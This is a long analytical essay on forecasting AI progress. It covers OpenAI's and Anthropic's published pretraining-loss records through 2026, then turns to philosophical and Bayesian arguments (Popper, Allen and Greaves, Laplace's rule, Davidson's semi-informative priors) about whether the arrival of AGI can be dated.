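The figures OpenAI has since published show that the reports were right about its pretraining. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023, and GPT-4o had 0.904 in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a bigger model that predicted better, with a loss of 0.876, as a scaling law would suggest. But OpenAI had already released o1, which was better at most of what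 people wanted despite its higher loss.

AI capabilities were growing faster than before when OpenAI's pretraining loss plateaued, so it would have been a serious mistake to take the reports as a sign that AI progress was stalling. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 onward as it had before. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in that measure from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

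Sutskever's remark has proved more accurate than the headlines. He was saying that more of the same would no longer be enough and that research would matter more. Progress could still be fast if the research succeeded.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, so the best way to follow progress is to track how good the predictors are.

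In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend gave a speedup of between four and ten times.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, with a loss of 0.902. At the end of 2025, a forecaster with these figures could have extended the slow line from that point. A fall of 0.022 a year over the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 comes to 0.035, which gives a forecast of about 0.87. Starting from GPT-4.5 instead would have given about 0.84.

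GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out that November, had a loss of 0.761. The slow line would not have reached that level until 2031 if it started from o3, or 2030 if it started from GPT-4.5. The error was three or four times the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, so ordinary variation between models doesn't explain it. (Cotra and Denain found the slope of 0.022 with the 2026 models in view, so a forecaster in 2025 would have calculated a slightly different one.)

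A model with a loss of 0.87 gives the right token a typical probability of 42%, and one with a loss of 0.761 gives it 47%. Despite this small difference, the model at about 0.76 was the one that began producing major results in mathematics, according to Pachocki, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI also had an unreleased model at 0.732, which METR left out of its fit.

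### Why the loss fell so fast

One possible cause is AI-assisted research. By 2026, models were writing most of the leading companies' code and helping to run their experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If AI-assisted research also explains OpenAI's curve, loss should keep falling quickly, and perhaps fall faster, because each better model would help to build the next.

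The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. Help from AI should build up gradually as models improve, and much of the research behind a model from early 2026 must have happened in 2024 and 2025, when AI agents were less useful. Other companies with equally good agents should also have seen their losses drop at about the same time.

Capability trends raise a similar doubt. In a late 2026 post to the long-running forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argued that the rate of progress had doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's acceleration looks much the same on a chart, so it may just be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

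Another explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI had a backlog of unused ideas and computers. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 probably followed five or six months later, which left enough time for another large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed whatever had been going wrong, applied the ideas it had saved up, and then used the computers it had acquired in the meantime.

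Saved-up ideas can be more useful than they first seemed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small experiments and a lot in large ones. As a made-up example, a method might improve efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A company that couldn't complete large runs would accumulate such ideas with little benefit, and its models' loss would drop sharply once the large runs worked.

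If the backlog explanation is right, the steep line won't last, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

The fall might also be partly due to how OpenAI measures loss. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and it is all code, which recent models see more of in training. A model could improve at code without improving much at anything else.

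Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, has some evidence that measuring loss on code is not a serious problem. He compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and found much the same relation between loss and capability whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. The result may not hold for OpenAI's models, which he could not test.

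OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5% more text into each token, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher, because each token would contain more to guess. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would hide a real improvement. That could make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it can't explain a fall that began almost two years after the change.

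The backlog explanation fits best so far, because it accounts for both the flat years and the fall, and for why both were so pronounced at OpenAI. AI-assisted research could also have contributed, by helping OpenAI work through its backlog faster. OpenAI could test the measurement explanation by publishing the same models' losses on several other texts, per character instead of per token.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

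If loss measures intelligence and began falling seven times as fast in early 2026, capability scores should have started rising faster too. But the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising with no visible change of pace, and so did METR's own index, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used alongside other measures.

METR offered a possible reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures in a research note of December 5, 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model's test score depends on how well it predicts the next token and how well it uses a long series of tokens to work toward an answer. Base-model loss measures only prediction, while the capability indices reflect both abilities because they let models write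 as much as the task requires.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an index rises by 16 points a year. In 2025, 3 of those points might have come from better prediction and 13 from better use of long reasoning. In 2026, 11 might have come from prediction and 5 from reasoning. The index would rise in a straight line while the loss curve bent sharply. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports. Its weakness is that the slowdown in one ability has to cancel the speed-up in the other quite closely, which would be something of a coincidence.

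There is better evidence that the two abilities do not always go together. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That training comes after pretraining, so it can raise capability without changing the base model's loss.

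Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. But across the whole table, the model with by far the lowest loss also has by far the highest score. Loss is a reasonable guide to large differences between models, but a poor one when the differences are small and the models had different later training.

Among the 19 models Ivanov compared, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at any given level of loss, while the best downloadable models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress did not come from better prediction (the uncertainty range is about a third to three quarters). If that also held at the leading companies, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress by roughly half, at least for a while. Nobody knows how long reinforcement learning could keep improving models once pretraining had stopped.

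### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reservations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of his company's models on December 4, 2026. Anthropic used a different test text from OpenAI's, so only the changes in loss over time are worth comparing. The annual rates below are calculated from the values reported by 机器之心.

| Period | From | To | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
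| March 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 1 (0.313) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) | 0.027 |
| June 2024 to April 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.279) | Mythos Preview (0.250) | 0.016 |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview (0.250) | Best unreleased model (0.225) | 0.043 |

According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The last row of the table exaggerates the speed because it sets a model that Anthropic hasn't released yet against the release date of an older one. The company's best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237.

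Anthropic also relies heavily on AI in its research, but its curve has only a mild bend. That counts against the idea that AI-assisted research caused OpenAI's sudden drop. The backlog explanation is consistent with the difference, because Anthropic had no comparable flat stretch to catch up from.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he has three objections to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to set common limits, agreeing not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Each objection is also a reason for caution when looking for plateaus in loss curves.

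Loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, so it can suggest a plateau while models are still getting better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5 over eight months.

Companies could also make their models' losses look worse than they are. They could change how training winds down, or train partly toward a goal other than predicting the next token, without making the finished product less capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose very little by doing this. No company has had a reason to do it so far, but if limits on loss came into force, a curve that leveled off just above the limit would be weak evidence of a plateau.

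Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. Such a limit could therefore stop loss from falling while capability continued to rise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already announced a deliberate delay in November, saying the company would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next leading model. On a chart of loss against dates, a delay like that would look the same as a failure, even though the cause is that inputs have stopped growing.

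### What a forecaster can know in advance

Some causes of a plateau are visible before they take effect. Developers announce their data centers years ahead, so outsiders can estimate how much compute will be available. Outsiders can also estimate how much human text remains and use a scaling law to calculate the effect of running out. Researchers inside a company can train small models with a new recipe and use the results to predict a large model's loss fairly well, provided that the large training run works. OpenAI's record suggests that it is easy to underestimate how hard it is to make a large run work.

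Trend data are much less useful for telling whether a flat stretch is a pause or the end. In December 2025, OpenAI's nearly flat curve could have been due to an unfavorable scaling law, the company's failure to get its large runs to work, or a shortage of good data. Only the models of 2026 showed that progress could resume, and researchers still disagree about why it did. Neural network researchers in the 1990s were in a similar position but had to wait much longer to find out.

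The steep stretch since February 2026 is just as ambiguous. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. The date at which the company gets to 0.70 depends entirely on which part of the record one extends:

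| Rate a forecaster extends | Fall per year | Loss reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | February 2027 |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.04 | Autumn 2027 |
| METR's line up to February 2026 | 0.022 | Spring 2028 |

The first date is soon enough to be a useful test. If OpenAI trains a model at about 0.70 by early spring, the backlog explanation becomes less convincing, because a backlog should be running out by then. A slower fall would support the backlog explanation, unless OpenAI had held back for safety reasons.

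Even with a correct forecast of the loss, we wouldn't know what a model at that level could do. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from what happened at 0.76, when the results in mathematics began. It may well be right, but no scaling law connects a particular loss to, say, continual learning or reliable housework. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs such an ability can accept the steepest line in the table and still expect models at the end of that line to lack the ability.

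Forecasters can at least test their methods on past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes fitting several kinds of curve to part of the record and checking which best predicts the rest. On three of four capability measures, curves with an acceleration did better than a straight line. The same test would have failed on OpenAI's loss at the end of 2025, because nothing in the data from earlier models would have made a fitted curve bend in February 2026.

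OpenAI's loss record contains one large break in four years, and the Epoch index has one over about the same length of time. Anyone who extends a single line for ten years, flat or steep, is assuming that there will be no more such breaks.

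## Whether the arrival of an undiscovered idea can be dated

A trend line doesn't help a forecaster if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had. Premise 4 of the numbered argument is that nobody can date the arrival of such an idea. Philosophers defended this premise long before anyone applied it to AI. Part of what they said is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to draw a conclusion about dates from that part.

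### Popper's predictor and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against predicting new ideas in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book directed at Marxists and others who believed they had found laws governing the course of history. He argued that what people know strongly influences what happens, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where new knowledge affects it.

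Popper defended the middle step with a logical argument. If a predictor, either a person or a machine, works out today what it will discover next year, it has made the discovery today and has nothing left to predict. If it gets the answer only next year, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. A cleverer predictor has the same problem, because it only makes the discovery sooner.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre tells a story about predicting an undiscovered idea. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because the predictor has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre meant this to apply only to radically new concepts, not to predictions of a faster version of something that already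 exists.

The same argument applies to AGI. If somebody announced exactly which idea would give a model flexible memory, researchers could start building it immediately, and the idea would no longer be missing. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered idea therefore can't list the remaining work and estimate how long each stage will take, as the manager of a building project would.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

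The inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast that a singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, would come by 2045. Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this date in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to work by 2045.

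They doubted the first because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted a passage in which they said that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain would run into the same problem, since a perfect diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't show how the parts work together in flight. They thought the brake also applied to AI research.

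Allen and Greaves also argued, independently of the brake, that science advances irregularly, with flashes of insight between long stretches of slow work, and that "truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted".

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen with three main points in *Kurzweil responds*. The first was that unpredictable events can add up to a predictable total. Nobody can predict where a particular gas molecule will be in a minute, but the pressure of the gas follows a simple law. The second was that software had been improving quickly, as well as hardware. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, and better algorithms accounted for much more of the gain than faster processors did. The third was that the brain's design has limited complexity, because the human genome contains only about 50 million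 bytes after compression.

The comparison with a gas works if AGI depends on thousands of small improvements, because good luck with some offsets bad luck with others, but not if AGI depends on a single idea. So Kurzweil's answer assumes that premise 2 (current methods cannot produce X) is false, or at least that X consists of many small pieces. The genome argument limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still take a long time to find, as Ord's example of Euclid and later geometry illustrates.

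### Which of Allen's premises have failed

The most important premise was that nobody could create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Within days, Cannon (2011) rejected it in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replying that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was right that understanding wasn't necessary, but developers managed without it by training networks rather than by scanning. They trained the networks on text and scored the networks' attempts at problems, and the networks acquired grammar, common sense and mathematical reasoning without anyone having a good theory of how people do these things.

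Developers don't understand the results very well either. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, said that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Allen and Greaves, by contrast, expected slow progress in understanding to hold back capability.

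| Premise in 2011 | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human-level software needs a deep understanding of cognition | Overtaken for most of the abilities that AI has reached, and open for the rest |
| AI research is far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch | Much weaker, though continual learning and reliability are still missing |
| AI research isn't improving exponentially | Overtaken on some measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete |
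| A detailed understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045 | Still plausible, but AI no longer seems to depend on it |
| Breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted | Still standing |

The remaining abilities may be the ones that require understanding, as a defender of Allen could argue, but people could have said the same of grammar in 2011. The claim therefore needs an argument specific to a remaining ability, such as continual learning.

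The last row of the table is a problem for Allen and Greaves themselves, who wrote that the singularity would be "a very long time coming". That is a prediction about when breakthroughs will arrive, and they can't consistently hold that such predictions fail and also rule out 2045. AI Impacts makes the related criticism that a qualitative argument that progress is slow and the goal is distant doesn't show whether researchers will reach it by a specific date, because that would require measuring both the speed and the distance.

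### What the philosophical argument rules out

Popper and MacIntyre showed that nobody can state a new idea before having it. Premise 4 is instead about the chance that somebody will have the idea by a certain year. To connect the two, a sceptic has to add that estimating when an idea will come requires knowing what it is.

In many ordinary cases, people can estimate how many new ideas will arrive, or how long they will take, without knowing what the ideas are. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without being able to describe one of the inventions. Similarly, anyone can look up how long well-known conjectures have tended to stay open, even though mathematicians can't state a proof they haven't found.

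MacIntyre's story also depends on describing the wheel by how it is built. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without knowing how to build a wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. AGI and most of the missing abilities on the sceptics' lists are likewise described by what a system can do rather than how it works. The philosophical argument therefore supports premise 3 (nobody knows what would produce X) much better than premise 4.

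*Transformative research is not easily predicted* reports on interviews and surveys of 78 ecologists whose work had changed their field. Most of their projects had begun with modest, incremental goals, and people recognized their importance only later. Most of the ecologists thought that transformative research was unpredictable and typically grew out of incremental research. This supports Allen and Greaves, because if scientists often can't recognize a breakthrough while working on it, they can hardly set a date for one. But if breakthroughs typically grow out of ordinary research, the amount of ordinary research should give some indication of how often they occur.

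In a 1937 article, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such matters as a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. On this view, a radically new idea doesn't belong to any class of similar events whose frequency could serve as a guide.

Keynes was probably right that such probabilities have no firm basis, but that doesn't make them all equally good. If no distribution had better support than any other, a 99% chance that the missing idea arrives next Tuesday would be as reasonable as a chance of one in ten thousand, which nobody believes. Keynes also admitted that people have to act anyway. A ministry that doesn't prepare for AGI arriving in the next ten years is acting as if the chance were low, and it should be able to say roughly how low.

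If the remaining steps are unknown, a forecaster can't make the estimate in the most natural way, by working out what fraction of the job is done and how fast the rest is going. The forecaster has to look instead at how long people have been trying and how long comparable efforts have taken.

### Laplace's rule

Around 1800, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise was the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. Each sunrise makes low values less probable, and after *n* sunrises the chance of another is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the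 record, one with a sunrise and one without.

The same rule works for failures. The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had gone 70 years without producing AGI. (Anyone who thinks a current model already qualifies would stop the count at that model.) If each year is a trial, the two imaginary trials bring the total to 72, with one success. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/72, or about 1.4%. This is the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet.

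For the next ten years, it is easiest to calculate the chance of ten more failures:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 71/81, or 87.7%. The chance of AGI within ten years is the remaining 12.3%.

The estimate for the next ten years is weak because it relies on a uniform prior that is too optimistic about the early years. That prior gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance by 1966. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have started with those odds, even though some of the researchers at Dartmouth were optimistic.

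### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the uniform prior. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly note saying how much work went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. What should this person believe about the coming years? (Davidson's AGI also has to cost no more than a human worker.)

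The most important choice is the chance of success in the first year. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with four other kinds of achievement:

| Comparison | What it suggests for the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | About 1 in 300 on a cautious reading, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were working on in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or the method would predict too many of them at once |
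| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130, because there have been so few |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considered the first comparison the most relevant. It includes 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The cautious reading allows for failed efforts being easier to forget. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure, but called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

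The calculation works as before. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is:

*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

The uniform prior is the case where *N* is 2, which gives 10 / (1 + 70 + 10), or 10/81, as before. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the result is 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 10/379. That is 2.6%, about a fifth of the result under the uniform prior.

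| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2026, as seen from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 59% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The prior matters so much because 70 years of failure would greatly surprise a forecaster who expected quick success but not one who didn't. They would lower the first forecaster's yearly chance of success from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72, but the second's only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A forecaster who arrives at 1% for the next decade is therefore pessimistic mostly because of the starting assumption, and the 70 years add very little.

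People often argue that AGI can't be close because decades of attempts have failed. Davidson found that this record of failure is a good reason to lower very high estimates of the probability of AGI, but that it can't justify very low ones. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must either have believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on other evidence.

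A forecaster also has to decide how firmly to hold the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 failures will end at 1 in 200 on Davidson's preferred setting, at 1 in 110 if very stubborn, and at 1 in 1,100 if very easily discouraged. This choice matters less when the starting estimate is low, because a low estimate has less room to fall.

### Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible

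The priors discussed so far all assume that AGI will come eventually if people keep trying. A sceptic might start with, say, a 10% chance that it is impossible. Each year without AGI should then raise that figure, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely otherwise.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 research fields like AI, 100 have an impossible goal. After 70 years, those 100 have all failed. Under the uniform prior, only 1 in 71 of the other 900 is still without success, which is about 13 fields. The impossible goals then account for 100 of the 113 fields still trying, or 89%. Under the prior of 1 in 300, a possible goal has an 81% chance (299/369) of going 70 years without success, so about 729 of the 900 are still trying. The 100 fields with impossible goals are then only 12% of the roughly 829 still trying.

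This reverses the order of the two forecasts. The forecaster with the uniform prior, who began as by far the more optimistic, now gives AGI an 11% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 12.3% chance of arriving within ten years, or 1.4% overall. The forecaster with the prior of 1 in 300 gives 88% and 2.6%, or 2.3% overall.

The probability that AGI is impossible jumps from 10% to 89% only because the calculation starts out almost sure, in 1956, that AGI will arrive within a decade if it is possible. The jump doesn't reflect anything known about minds or machines. Davidson treats such large jumps as a reason to reject high probabilities of AGI arriving in the first year. A serious case that AGI is impossible needs other grounds, such as a proof.

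The same jump shows how much the uniform prior depends on the unit of time. If a forecaster counts months instead of years, the same record contains 840 failures. The chance of AGI in the next ten years, if AGI is possible, stays about the same at 12.5%, but the chance that it is impossible rises from 89% to 99%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Davidson's method avoids this because he sets the first-trial chance by how likely success should be over a fixed period, for example the first 100 years. A forecaster who switches to months then starts with a smaller chance per trial, and the results stay the same.

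### Why calendar years may be the wrong unit

If ideas come from people working on problems and running experiments, a forecaster should measure how much research has been done rather than how many years have passed. Counting years gives 1975, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, when the leading companies spent many billions of dollars on it.

Mathematics in 2026 shows how forecasts based on past rates can fail. A forecaster using the yearly rate of 1 in 170 for well-known conjectures would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being resolved that year. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, and AI systems settled the Navier-Stokes and matrix multiplication problems the same autumn. Picking out those problems afterwards exaggerates the surprise, since many others stayed open. But the old rate clearly wasn't a good guide once AI began working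 on the problems, because it measured how often human mathematicians had succeeded at a particular level of effort.

Davidson tried two other units. One was a 1% increase in all the research anyone had ever done on AI. He used percentages because ideas seem to get harder to find, so that each further step takes more work than the last. The total number of researchers in the United States had been growing by about 4.3% a year, while papers on AI had been growing by about 11%, so AI got roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. The other unit was a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, depend heavily on the unit:

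| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave some weight to each unit and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His published estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

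Applying Davidson's figures for research growth to the worked example turns 70 years into about 174 trials and the next ten years into about 25. With the prior of 1 in 300, this raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 2.6% to about 5%. His compute estimates, however, already look out of date. He gave about half the weight to a scenario in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

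A sceptic has a good reply to all of this. If AGI needs an idea far from current methods, then work on current methods may not count as looking for it. A thousand people making language models cheaper to run are perhaps no more likely to discover flexible memory than a thousand people designing bridges. In that case, the right unit is research on alternatives, which is much scarcer and may not have grown nearly as fast. But the ecologists' experience points the other way, and so does the history of reasoning models, which came from people working on language models. (If AI systems themselves take over part of the search, counting human researchers will also be wrong.)

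### Counting breakthroughs instead of AGI

The method can also be applied more directly to the breakthrough the sceptic is waiting for, since AI has had breakthroughs before. If backpropagation, the pretraining of large language models and reinforcement learning for reasoning count as breakthroughs, there have been three in 70 years. Adding the two imaginary years, one of them a success, gives a chance of 4/72, or about 1 in 18, that another will come next year. Over ten years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 42%.

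That is much higher than any of the estimates above for AGI in the next ten years, but it is the chance of another idea of roughly that importance, which might have nothing to do with flexible memory or whatever else is missing. It also depends on a list that somebody made with hindsight. Leaving out reasoning models would lower the figure, and adding the network design behind modern language models would raise it. Still, the figure suggests that a sceptic waiting for one more idea of this size shouldn't assume the wait will be long.

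AGI may need several ideas, and Davidson found that assuming so can slightly raise the estimate. He compared a model in which AGI takes one achievement with another in which it takes 100 independent ones. He adjusted them so that both gave AGI the same chance of arriving in the first 100 years. With the prior of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 6.9% with 100. If AGI needs many achievements, it almost certainly won't come in the early decades, so more of the probability falls in the later ones.

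This result assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about how many of the achievements are still to come. Someone who knows that two independent ideas are missing, each with a 2.6% chance of arriving in the next ten years, should put the chance of getting both at 0.07%. A list of missing abilities therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the items on it depend on one another.

### How much weight the method can bear

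In a forum discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, one reader called the approach useless, objecting that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The model treats research as a series of separate attempts with a fixed chance of success, which is unrealistic. Davidson agrees but argues that this matters little, because other ways of spreading probability over the years give similar answers if they start from similar assumptions about how hard AGI is.

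A more serious limitation is how much evidence the method leaves out. The person in isolation since 1956 doesn't know about language models, the proofs of 2026 or the robots that still can't do housework. Davidson excluded such evidence on purpose, to get a starting point that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of current AI. He added that some people would consider the excluded evidence the most important. In 2026, that probably includes most people on both sides of the debate. A forecaster can still use the result as a check. Someone who gives a 90% or 0.1% chance for the next ten years should be able to point to the evidence that moved them so far from 2% or 5%.

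The method only partly answers the strong form of premise 4, that no probability has better support than any other. Some distributions are clearly unreasonable, such as one under which AGI was expected by 1966. But the reasonable ones still differ by a factor of ten or more, and another 20 years without AGI wouldn't bring them much closer together.

### The record of dated predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examines the track record of earlier AI forecasters. Of the 257 AI predictions it covers, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Forecasters in different decades predicted similar waits, so the expected date kept moving into the future.

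A cynical explanation is that 20 years is close enough to interest a funder or a reader, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it in the data.

Forecasts that always put AGI the same number of years away can still be well reasoned. If the hazard rate were 3.4% every year, then until AGI came, an honest forecaster would say every year that there was a 50% chance of it within 20 years. But a forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate should learn from each year without AGI and expect a longer wait. Under Laplace's rule, the wait for a 50% chance of AGI was one year in 1956 and is 71 years now. The predictions in the collection show little sign of such learning.

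The data are too weak to support much more than this. The compilers collected whatever predictions they could find, and people who give striking dates get quoted more often than people who say they don't know. Armstrong had to use a lot of judgment to turn vague statements into single dates. Many of the predictions also can't be marked wrong yet, since 15 to 25 years after 2012 is 2027 to 2037.

One of the best-known findings about AI predictions was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, which suggested that expertise didn't help. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction, and they agreed that the finding was an error.

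The study shows that forecasts giving a single date for AGI have had a poor record. It doesn't test forecasts that spread probability over many decades, because hardly anyone was making them. Davidson suggested testing such forecasts by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying his method to each, and checking whether about 10% of the events it gave a 10% chance happened.

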